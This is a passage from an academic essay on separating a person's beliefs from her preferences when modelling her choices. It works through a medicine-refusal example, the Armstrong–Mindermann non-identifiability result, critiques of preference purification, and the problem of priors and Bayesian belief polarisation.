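None of these standards is neutral in its effects, because each leaves some people's beliefs unchanged and replaces other people's. Only particular judgements can be belief-neutral, and a belief-neutral judgement holds whichever standard the modeller picks. The standards differ in the information they require and in how far someone can defend them without assuming that a contested worldview is true.

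| Standard | What it needs as input | Neutrality of justification |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating with the person's own probabilities | Her prior, and how probable she thinks the evidence is under each hypothesis | Strong, since the case for it starts from her own beliefs, but it leaves her starting beliefs uncorrected |
| Bayesian updating with public error rates | Her prior, and likelihood ratios from an outside source | Holds among people who accept the source, such as the two physicists |
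| The truth as the modeller knows it | The modeller's own beliefs | None where those beliefs are in dispute |
| The person's own standards of reasoning | What she counts as a good reason, and which of her standards win when they conflict | Strong, but standards that forbid revision protect themselves |
| Open deliberation | The arguments, their order, and an estimate of how she would respond | Holds if all sides accept the procedure and its result doesn't depend on who speaks first |
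| Rules suited to limited minds | A description of her environment and a measure of success | Holds where people agree on what counts as success |

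## Separating what a person believes from what she wants

All of these standards require a modeller to know Ana's utilities, and most also require knowing her beliefs. The examples so far have stipulated both. A real modeller can observe only what Ana does, and perhaps what she says, and has to infer her beliefs and utilities from that. The modeller can't correct Ana's beliefs without first distinguishing them from her wants.

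### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a modeller watches Ana refuse the medicine but doesn't know whether she has read the trial report. She may be a worried Ana who hasn't read it and puts the chance of harm at 0.30. Taking the medicine is then worth 70 to her and refusing is worth 80, so she refuses. Or she may be a reluctant Ana who has read it and puts the chance of harm at 1/15. Taking the medicine is then worth 93.3 to her, but she dislikes medicines so much that refusing is worth 95, so she refuses too.

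The modeller now sets the chance of harm to 1/15. The worried Ana then accepts the medicine, but the reluctant Ana still refuses because her belief was already correct. If the modeller mistakes her for the worried Ana, he will press her to take a medicine that she has considered on good evidence and turned down.

Ana refuses whenever 100 × (1 − *h*) is less than *r*, where *h* is the chance of harm and *r* is the value of refusing. A single refusal rules out some pairs of *h* and *r* but leaves infinitely many, which further choices can narrow down. If everyone agrees that another medicine has a 10% chance of harm, taking it is worth 90, so the worried Ana takes it and the reluctant Ana doesn't.

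Bets on the medicine itself seem to work even better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer a person's beliefs from the money bets she accepts, assuming that she prefers more money to less and better odds to worse. If those beliefs differ from the observed frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin count the difference as a mistake and work out what she would have chosen without it. The worried Ana would pay up to £18 for a ticket that pays £60 if the medicine is harmful, while the reluctant Ana would pay only £4.

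### When the stakes depend on the facts

Inferring a probability from the price of a ticket also requires assuming that a pound is worth as much to Ana if the medicine is harmful as if it is safe. Suppose her sister already takes the same medicine. If it is harmful, her sister will fall ill and the family will live on Ana's earnings, so Ana's money and health will matter six times as much. This version of Ana, whom we can call Ana the breadwinner, hasn't read the report, but for reasons of her own she puts the chance of harm at only 1/15.

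| | Worried Ana | Reluctant Ana | Ana the breadwinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.30 | 1/15 | 1/15 |
| Utility of taking it, if safe / if harmful | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 75 / −360 |
| Utility of refusing, if safe / if harmful | 80 / 80 | 95 / 95 | 60 / 0 |
| Refusing beats taking by | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Most she would pay for the £60 ticket | £18 | £4 | £18 |
| Her choice if the chance of harm were 1/15 | Take it | Refuse | Refuse |

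The breadwinner pays £18 for the ticket even though she thinks the medicine is unlikely to cause harm, because £60 would be so useful if it did. She and the worried Ana make the same choice in every gamble that depends on whether the medicine is safe.

Utility is state-dependent when an outcome's value depends on the state, meaning the way the world turns out to be. A person who maximises expected utility compares two options by multiplying the difference in their utilities in each state by that state's probability, then adding up the results. Suppose we replace her probabilities *p* with different ones *q*, none of them zero, and multiply the utility difference in each state by *p*/*q*. The products stay the same, so her choices fit both sets of probabilities equally well. Savage's theory derives a unique set of probabilities from a person's choices only by assuming that an outcome's value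 is the same in every state.

There are ways around this, but each needs more than ordinary choices. The economist Jacques Drèze showed that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities when the person can influence which state occurs. Suppose the manufacturer could make the medicine slightly less likely to be harmful, but not by enough to change Ana's decision. The worried Ana would pay nothing for that, since refusing is worth 80 to her whether or not the medicine is harmful, but the breadwinner would pay because her family is much better off if the medicine is safe.

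In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind used hypothetical choices instead. They assumed that a person can say what she would choose if the states had certain stated probabilities, that these answers obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and that they fit her actual preferences within each state. Under those assumptions, her actual probabilities are uniquely determined. The worried Ana says she would take the medicine if the chance of harm were exactly 1/15, and the breadwinner says she would refuse it.

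That question is almost the same as the one an idealised preference model is meant to answer. If Ana can answer it reliably, the modeller hardly needs to estimate her utilities. But the modeller then has to rely on what Ana says about a belief she doesn't hold. She can probably imagine that a medicine is less risky than she thinks. It would be much harder for her to imagine that the God she has worshipped all her life doesn't exist, and some of her wants might change along with that belief.

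State-dependence is less of a problem for Bayesian updating than it first appears. If the modeller leaves Ana's prior alone and only applies the trial's likelihood ratio of 1/6, the breadwinner's odds of harm fall from 1:14 to 1:84 and she takes the medicine, just as the worried Ana does. They choose alike because the products of probability and utility difference are the same for both women, and the update multiplies those products by the same factors. Their choices can differ only when the modeller replaces the prior, for example by setting the chance of harm before any trial at 1/15. So a modeller who corrects starting beliefs has to separate beliefs from utilities more carefully than one who only adds evidence.

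### Why simplicity does not settle it

So far we have assumed that Ana calculates correctly from her beliefs, whether or not they are true. Real people also miscalculate, forget and give in to temptation, so a modeller can explain the same behaviour in many more ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

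One model divides a person into a reward function, which measures how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases, so a false belief would also belong there. Even if an observer knew the environment and exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

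The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They show that three absurd explanations of any person are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- She wants nothing at all, and merely behaves as she does.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and succeeds perfectly.
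- She wants, at each moment, to avoid doing exactly what she is doing, and fails perfectly.

The proof is that any complete explanation of Ana generates her behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few lines of code, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be. The best account of what Ana wants and how she pursues it can also be altered so that every want is reversed and the planner aims at the opposite of what it receives. The altered program produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

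The result depends on the programming language being able to express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Taking computing time into account doesn't make simplicity a reliable guide to the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account must contain a great deal of detail about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself for anyone who hopes to help Ana.

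A helper faced with such an ambiguity has to choose, because he will act on what he takes Ana to want. In physics, the ambiguity would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, points out that someone who only wants predictions doesn't need to choose between two theories that make identical ones.

An example in the paper shows how opposite wants can lead to the same action when beliefs also differ. Alice holds a full house at poker, and only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that she will probably lose.

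Most people would find out by watching Alice play when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because observers already make many assumptions about how people pursue what they want. They call these normative assumptions, and think humans must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem also covers only behaviour. An observer who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but would still need to know what each part of the procedure stood for.

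### Inferring beliefs, wants and biases together

Researchers who design such models therefore have to build in assumptions, and several had been doing so for years. The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed Bayesian theory of mind, in which a program uses Bayes' rule to work out which beliefs and wants best explain a person's actions, on the assumption that she acts sensibly given those beliefs and wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended this approach to people who are also impatient and inconsistent. Its example is a walker on a small map looking for somewhere to eat. The method has five parts.

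1. **Beliefs.** The walker gives a probability to each way the map might be, such as 0.9 that the noodle shop is open. He may be wrong, but he updates by Bayes' rule on what he sees.
2. **Wants.** Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a moment later, so a place can be tempting at the door and disappointing afterwards.
3. **Impatience.** An outcome *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its utility. With *k* = 1 and days as steps, $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so he prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as 3.44 and $100 in 30 days as 3.23, so for now he prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind. A naive walker doesn't foresee this and a sophisticated one does.
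4. **Noise.** He usually picks the option with the higher expected utility, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power α times its expected utility, so he chooses at random if α is zero and almost never slips if it is very large.
5. **Inversion.** The program goes through many combinations of these features. For each, it calculates how probable the observed walk would be and multiplies by the combination's prior probability, using priors that are uniform within set limits.

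If θ stands for one complete combination of features, the last step is

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta) \times P(\theta).$$

The same calculation works for Ana. The modeller sets α at 0.1 and gives the worried and the reluctant Ana equal prior probabilities. The worried Ana would refuse with probability 0.73, because refusing is better for her by 10. The reluctant Ana would refuse with probability only 0.54, because the options are nearly equal for her. After seeing one refusal, the modeller should be 57% sure that Ana is worried. The worried Ana and the breadwinner would refuse with the same probability, so no number of such refusals would help the modeller tell them apart.

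Evans and colleagues tried the program on a few short walks. In one, the walker sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. The program infers either that he acts very erratically or that he is naive and values the cafe somewhat more than the donuts. He wouldn't have headed for the cafe if he valued donuts more, and he would have got there if he valued the cafe much more. In another walk, he takes a longer route to the cafe. He may be avoiding the donut store, or may have been heading for a noodle shop that he didn't know was closed.

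Three experiments compared the program with human judges. In the first, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice and knew that he had accurate beliefs. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of his route. In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the donut walk and 40 for the long way round. The three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk were the same for the program and the people. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which fits the route only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

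In the third experiment, 50 people saw the walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought he did. A program without impatience would have inferred that he preferred donuts. The match between 54% and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is one observer's confidence. The paper gives the 54% a margin of seven points either way, which includes an even split, and the usual margin for 50 independent answers would be about 14 points.

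The walker is a figure on a grid, so nobody can check the program's answers or the judges' answers against what he really wants. The experiments show that a program with these assumptions interprets him much as ordinary people do. Evans and colleagues list finding better tests than human opinion as a priority for later work.

### Adding reasons and speech

When a person's choices don't show what she wants, her reasons can help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A program already given the fact that Ben hates anchovies will infer that he made a mistake. The paper proposes inferring wants from other wants as well as from actions. For example, anyone can tell that a stranger would avoid a scorpion in his bedroom, even without having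 seen him do it, because he wants to stay healthy.

The proposal is useful for correcting beliefs because it records why a person wants something. Suppose Miriam wants to avoid flu, which is worth 100 to her, and believes a vaccination will cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Vaccination is then worth 15 to her. If it would actually cut her risk only to 10%, it is worth 10. An ordinary list of utilities would contain the entry "vaccination, 15", and the modeller could not tell from it how correcting her belief should change that number. The paper offers a formula for this calculation but no experiment, and the program still needs information about which of Miriam's wants are basic and which depend on beliefs.

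Speech fits the same framework, since a remark is an action that some states of mind make more probable than others. Suppose Ana says she is afraid the medicine will hurt her. Perhaps 60% of people who put the chance of harm at 0.30 would say this, and 10% of those who put it at 1/15. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the modeller's confidence that she is worried rather than reluctant from 57% to 89%. It also helps the modeller distinguish the worried Ana from the breadwinner, which betting cannot do.

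The modeller has to assume that people's remarks usually reflect their beliefs. The assumption is sensible, but observing behaviour alone can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows all of a person's behaviour, which includes her speech, so their result still applies when people say what they believe. A patient who dislikes doctors may also call a drug dangerous rather than admit her dislike.

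### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that there may be no hidden wants for the modeller to find. They criticize what they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Economists who use this approach treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. Infante and colleagues say this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

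"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is nearer the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can let the position of the food decide, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. In that case Joe has no purified preference between cake and fruit, and more information won't produce one.

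Hausman replied that a purified preference need not come from an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, anyone can see that he would prefer fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that Joe regrets the cake when standing in front of the mirror, but might have regretted the fruit if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking Joe which mood shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on his mood. The donut walker raises the same difficulty, because somebody had to decide that his impatience was a bias and not a want. The program treats the cafe as his preference because it measures preference before impatience takes effect.

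Another of their examples concerns beliefs more directly. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using answers the patient once gave about hypothetical risks. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to correct such answers when they are inconsistent. Infante and colleagues test the method on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000, which is inconsistent with their first choice under expected utility theory.

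No utilities can produce both choices. Let nothing be worth 0, $2,500,000 be worth 1 and $500,000 be worth *a*. Choosing the certain prize requires *a* to exceed 0.10 + 0.89*a*, so 0.11*a* must exceed 0.10. The other choice requires 0.10 to exceed 0.11*a*. The proposed method assumes that people distort the probabilities, and it restores the true ones. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and if asked for the chance of a 1% outcome, they would say 1%. They only behave "as if" they had false beliefs, so the method corrects beliefs they don't have.

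This objection seems right about the Allais paradox and plausible about the cake, but it is less convincing in Ana's case. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake, because everyone can rank the tariffs by price. Fred's diamond is similar. The worried Ana has an actual belief that she can state, and the trial report is evidence about it. But the critics' warning applies if the modeller infers her belief from her choices alone, because a strong dislike of medicines or a special fear of the worst outcome can lead to the same choices as a false probability.

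### Whether a useful description is enough

A defender can reply that the model is meant to describe what Ana does, not to identify anything inside her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may describe something as having beliefs and desires whenever this is a good way to make sense of what it does, a policy he called the intentional stance. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, propose a numerical version of this stance as a foundation for judging people's welfare. On this view, the probability of 0.30 and the utility of 80 are parts of a description and need not exist separately in Ana's brain.

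Infante and colleagues would accept a modest version of this. They compare it to an economist who has to give every worker one home address, although some workers have two homes and some have none. A doctor may tidy up a patient's answers in the same way to reach a decision, but they think she may not claim that the patient had the tidy preferences all along. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to keep more of the original idea by treating purified preferences as a matter of coherence among a person's attitudes, not as the product of a special reasoning process. This avoids the inner agent, but coherence alone leaves too many options open. Ana's inconsistent prior, error rates and posterior could be made coherent in at least three ways, which led to different choices.

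Economists and philosophers still disagree about how far the attack on inner agents succeeds. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls it powerful and looks for new foundations. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues against the claims that informed preferences don't exist or that nobody can reconstruct them.

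The appeal to useful description answers the charge of inventing a little person inside Ana, but it doesn't settle which description a modeller should use. The worried Ana and the breadwinner are equally useful for predicting which gambles she will accept, but they imply different things about what she would want if someone replaced her prior. If "useful" means useful for helping her, someone has to say what would count as help before choosing the description.

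### Who decides what counts as a mistake

This is the first place where the Bayesian standard can fail to be neutral. Suppose Ana starts with a 0.30 chance of harm, reads the favourable report, and still refuses. A modeller who assumes that she updated on the published error rates will infer that she now believes the chance is 1/15. To explain her refusal, he must conclude that refusing is worth more than 93.3 to her, so he leaves her choice alone. Another modeller allows that she may distrust drug trials. He infers that she believes the chance is 0.25, keeps the value of refusing at 80, and concludes that with the published error rates she would want the medicine. Both have seen the same refusal, but by assuming that Ana reasons like a good Bayesian, the first modeller has counted her distrust as part of what she wants rather than as an error to correct.

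Evans and colleagues' program models a walker who may start with false beliefs but always updates them by Bayes' rule. That assumption is harmless for someone looking for a noodle shop. But if a person weighs evidence by some other rule, like the islander who trusts the elders above any observation, the program could attribute his behavior to strange wants instead of to the way he reasons.

Beliefs are harder to separate from wants where worldviews differ. A man fasts from dawn to sunset for a month each year. One modeller says that he wants food and comfort like anyone else but believes God has commanded the fast, so he would eat lunch if he lost that belief. Another says that he wants to keep the fast for its own sake, as his parents did, and would do so even without the belief. Both accounts predict every meal he skips. An atheist may find the first more natural because it attributes behaviour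 she finds odd to a belief she rejects. A devout modeller might accept the same account but see no error in the belief, and think the man is mistaken only when he breaks the fast.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values can even depend on the order of the questions, so a person's assessment of her own rationality gives the modeller useful but inconclusive evidence.

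A modeller still doesn't have to guess. People from very different places agree that a man who drinks bleach from a water glass didn't want bleach, and assumptions that nearly everyone shares can fairly claim neutrality of justification. For less obvious cases, the modeller can state which departures he counts as errors and ask the person about them. Ana can say what she would do if the chance of harm were one in fifteen, and she may well be right. The fasting man can say whether he would fast if there were no God. If he replies that the question makes no sense to him, the modeller must either leave the belief and the want joined or separate them on his own authority.

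## Choosing the starting beliefs and the evidence

Suppose the modeller has separated Ana's beliefs from her wants and knows that she puts the chance of harm at 0.30. Bayes' rule determines how far a trial report should move that figure, but it would apply equally if she had started at 0.03 or 0.90. Philosophers call this lack of a basis in the rule for choosing a starting point the problem of the priors.

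A wary version of Ana has the same utilities but starts with a 0.90 probability of harm because a similar drug badly hurt her mother. She accepts the published error rates, so each favourable report divides her odds of harm by six, from 9:1 to 9:6, then 9:36, then 9:216.

| Favourable reports | Original Ana's chance of harm | Wary Ana's chance of harm | Wary Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Refuse |
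| 1 | 0.07 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | Indifferent |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.04 | Take it |

The reports have to be independent, meaning that an error in one trial doesn't make an error in the next more likely. If the second and third reports only reanalyse the data from the first trial, the wary Ana should stay at 0.60 and keep refusing.

If Ana starts out certain of harm, her odds are 1:0, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them at 1:0. Some philosophers therefore propose regularity, the principle that a rational prior must give every possibility a probability above zero. Regularity can't hold everywhere, because nobody can give a positive probability to each of the infinitely many points where a dart might land. A modeller could still require it for two hypotheses about a medicine, but it would exclude very little. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one in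 favour of harm satisfies regularity, and she would take the medicine after nine favourable reports.

Earlier evidence cannot settle the prior on its own. The wary Ana's 0.90 comes partly from what happened to her mother, but she needed some view of medicines before she could learn anything about them from that experience. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, illustrates this with a "superbaby" who knows every truth of logic but has had no experience. She must assign probabilities before she can start learning, so she cannot get those probabilities from evidence.

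### Whether enough evidence makes the prior irrelevant

Bayesians usually reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In the table, for example, the two Anas start 60 percentage points apart and end less than four points apart. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version. Suppose two people conditionalize on the same endless stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question at issue. Suppose also that the first person gives probability zero to everything to which the second gives probability zero. Then the first person is certain that their opinions will become arbitrarily close. If the second person also gives probability zero to everything to which the first does, both are certain of it.

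The condition on zeros is called absolute continuity. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that opinions essentially can't merge without it. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't require it and that it assumes a great deal of initial agreement. It also has little to do with how close two people's opinions are. Two people who give a claim probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 can satisfy it, but two who give it 0.000001 and zero can't.

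The theorem also shows only that both people are certain they will agree, and they could be wrong. The philosopher Clark Glymour similarly complained that a related theorem, about Bayesians converging on the truth, shows only that they are sure they will. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) likewise notes that Blackwell and Dubins's result, on the Bayesian interpretation, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs.

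A more practical difficulty is that Ana needs an answer this week, and the modeller doesn't have unlimited evidence. If he used the theorem by asking what she would believe after unlimited evidence, he would have to guess what that evidence would show, and his guess would come from his own beliefs.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

So far both Anas have agreed about how to read a favourable report. Now suppose a suspicious Ana thinks manufacturers with something to hide work hardest at producing good-looking trials, so that a favourable report is twice as likely if the medicine is harmful as if it isn't. With a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds of harm go from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises her probability that the medicine is harmful from 0.30 to 0.46. Two more such reports raise it to 0.77. The original Ana's probability falls to 0.002 after the same three reports. More generally,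 Nielsen and Stewart state that if two people start with different degrees of belief in a claim, a piece of evidence drives them further apart exactly when it lowers the belief of the person who believes the claim less and raises the belief of the person who believes it more.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this pattern, known as belief polarisation, can be rational, though psychologists have often treated it as plainly irrational. They describe two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more confident of his own diagnosis. This can happen even if the doctors agree entirely about medicine. Suppose high cholesterol is typical of the first disease in patients with low blood sugar, and of the second in patients with high blood sugar. The doctors then read the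 test differently because they have different opinions about this patient's blood sugar.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In it, 90% of patients in the two typical combinations have high cholesterol, compared with 10% in the other two. A doctor who is 80% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low gives a high cholesterol result a probability of 0.74 under the first disease and 0.26 under the second. If he initially gave the first disease a probability of 0.60, a high result raises it to 0.81. The same result lowers his colleague's probability for that disease from 0.40 to 0.19, because she is 80% sure that the blood sugar is high.

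If the disease alone determined how probable the result was, and the doctors agreed on those probabilities, the test would have to move them in the same direction. Polarisation requires a further belief that affects what the evidence means. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced of its original view. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2009) point out that this response could be consistent with Bayesian updating if readers believed that most researchers disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. The participants may not have believed this, but a modeller can't infer from the polarisation alone that anyone reasoned badly. In simulations, Jern, Chang and Kemp also found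 that such polarisation was relatively common in the class of models they considered.

Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which two people agree on the probability of a claim but end up far apart on it after a single coin toss. One person gives a claim G a probability of 0.1, and the other gives it 0.9. Both think the coin is fair and that the toss is unrelated to G. A second claim is true if the coin lands heads and G is true, or if it lands tails and G is false. Both people give this second claim 0.5. They then see the coin land heads, which makes the second claim true exactly if G is, so their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9.

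Bayesian updating does put one limit on polarisation. Dorst observes in *Rational Polarization* that *predictable* polarisation must be irrational under standard Bayesian assumptions. A person's current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. The original Ana gives probability 0.675 to ending up at 1/15 and 0.325 to ending up at about 0.785, and the average is 0.30. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions.

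This limit lets a modeller who keeps the standard assumptions test someone's reasoning without knowing the correct prior. The suspicious Ana takes a favourable report as a sign of harm, so she has to take an unfavourable one as a sign of safety. If she thinks that 90% of harmful medicines and 45% of safe ones get favourable reports, an unfavourable report should lower her estimate of the chance of harm to 0.07. If an unfavourable report would also raise her estimate, and every report is either favourable or unfavourable, no prior can make her reasoning consistent. The modeller can then call it mistaken without relying on his own opinion of the medicine.

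### Disagreement that survives unlimited evidence

The suspicious Ana disagrees sharply with the others about what a report means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even people who nearly agree about this may disagree substantially about the medicine, however many reports they see.

In a version of their example, two doctors follow an endless series of reports on whether a medicine is harmful. The first doctor starts with a 1/3 probability that it is, and the second with 2/3. The first is almost sure that reports are right very nearly 90% of the time, whether the medicine is safe or harmful, and the second is almost sure that the figure is very nearly 89%. Each doctor also assigns a tiny probability to the possibility that the reports follow some other pattern and carry no information.

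Suppose that 90% of the reports turn out favourable. The first doctor expected this frequency if the medicine was safe, so he becomes almost certain that it is. The second doctor gave this frequency the same tiny probability whether the medicine was safe or harmful, so his likelihood ratio for the whole series is 1 and his probability that the medicine is safe returns to 2/3. If 89% of the reports had been favourable, the second doctor would have become almost certain of safety and the first would have stayed at 1/3. Whatever the frequency, their final probabilities differ by at least about 1/3. Before seeing the reports, each doctor is nearly sure that he will learn the truth and that his colleague won't.

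This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. The doctors come to agree about how often future reports will be favourable, but they disagree about whether the medicine is safe, which is what Ana cares about.

The example relies on an abrupt cut-off. A doctor who expected 89% and saw 90% would more plausibly treat it as a near miss than decide that the reports were worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the result depends on how people spread their probability over surprising frequencies. In a standard class of cases, people fail to reach agreement if that probability falls slowly with distance from the expected figure, but they still reach it if the probability falls quickly, as in a bell curve. They also show that beliefs that eventually grow apart can stay close for a long time first. A modeller therefore shouldn't assume that shared evidence will bring people together, or that it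 usually leaves them divided.

### Where a modeller can get a prior

**The person's own prior.** This option respects Ana most because it starts from her own beliefs, which is also why it leaves the wary Ana at 0.60 after the trial. It is harder to apply than it sounds, because the modeller observes Ana's current beliefs, which already reflect some of her evidence. Suppose the wary Ana heard about the favourable report from a friend and correctly moved to 0.60. A modeller who takes 0.60 as her prior and then updates on the report will count the trial twice and get 0.20.

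**Known chances.** If Ana knows that a coin is fair, almost everyone agrees that she should give heads a probability of one half. David Lewis called the general rule the principal principle. Records of past medicines can also supply a starting probability. If 300 of 1,000 new medicines turned out harmful, 0.30 is a reasonable starting probability of harm. But the modeller still has to decide which medicines to count. If 70% of the drugs in the family that hurt Ana's mother were harmful, and the modeller starts from that figure, a favourable report lowers the chance of harm only to 0.28, and Ana should refuse.

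**A common prior.** Under the Harsanyi doctrine, people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two people who share a prior cannot agree to disagree. If their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge (each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows this, and so on), the two figures must be equal, however different the evidence behind them.

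Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat utilities as personal but not probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Faruk Gul questions whether a common prior makes sense when there was no earlier stage before people received their information. The two Anas, likewise, never had an earlier stage at which they shared the same outlook. Giving up the assumption is a problem for economics, where many results depend on it, although *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" without it.

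Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Ana, who is wary, may accept that other people's temperaments have nothing to do with which medicines are dangerous. To keep a prior that came from her own temperament, she would have to think that hers was an exception. That is uncomfortable to believe, and the argument has some force against anyone who defends a prior only by saying that it is hers. But it doesn't establish which prior probability everyone should share.

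The principle of indifference gives the same probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. With two possibilities, "safe" and "harmful", the chance of harm starts at 1/2 and a favourable report lowers it to 1/7, so Ana takes the medicine. With three, "safe", "harms the liver" and "harms the kidneys", the chance of harm starts at 2/3 and the same report lowers it to 1/4, so she refuses. Vallinder reports that many recent defenders accept that the answer depends on how the possibilities are described, and apply the principle only after someone has fixed a description. In that case, whoever writes the description determines the prior.

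**A simplicity prior.** The two physicists in Arbital's example agreed to start from a preference for simpler hypotheses. In the usual formal version, a hypothesis whose shortest description in some programming language is *n* binary digits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The weight therefore depends on the language. If "harmful" takes three more digits than "safe" in one language and three fewer in another, the prior odds of harm are 1:8 in the first and 8:1 in the second. For any two general-purpose languages, a program of fixed length can translate descriptions from one into the other, which limits how much a hypothesis's weight can differ between them. But a translation program of only 20 digits would still allow the weight to differ by a factor of about a million.

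The choice of language matters less when there is a lot of data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show that a forecaster who gives some weight to every hypothesis on a list that includes the true one will eventually predict as well as someone who knew which was true. Physicists who measure electrons can repeat the experiment as often as they like, but Ana has only one report, so the choice of language matters more in her case.

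The philosopher James Joyce doubts that a modeller should choose a single number as a prior. Vallinder presents Joyce's argument with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first contains fifty black and fifty white marbles, the second contains black and white marbles in an unknown proportion, and the third contains marbles of unknown colours. Only the evidence about the first urn justifies an exact probability of 0.5 that a random marble is black. For the others, Joyce would represent a person's belief by the set of all probabilities compatible with her evidence. A verdict then counts as settled only if every probability in the set supports it.

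Suppose the modeller uses every prior for harm from 0.10 to 0.90. After one favourable report, the chance of harm lies anywhere between 0.02 and 0.60, so the set doesn't settle whether to take the medicine. After three such reports, every member is at 0.04 or below, and taking the medicine is the better choice on all of them. But if the modeller uses every prior strictly between 0 and 1, no number of reports will narrow the range, because every posterior in that range can be reached from some prior in the set. Vallinder calls this belief inertia. He argues that it affects almost all the beliefs of anyone who insists on including every prior that the evidence allows, and that the choice of which priors to leave out is largely subjective.

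Evidence can even widen a person's range of probabilities. If someone is unsure whether to give claim G a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, seeing the coin toss in Nielsen and Stewart's example changes her probability for a related claim from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, whichever way the coin lands. Philosophers call this dilation and disagree about whether it is a defect.

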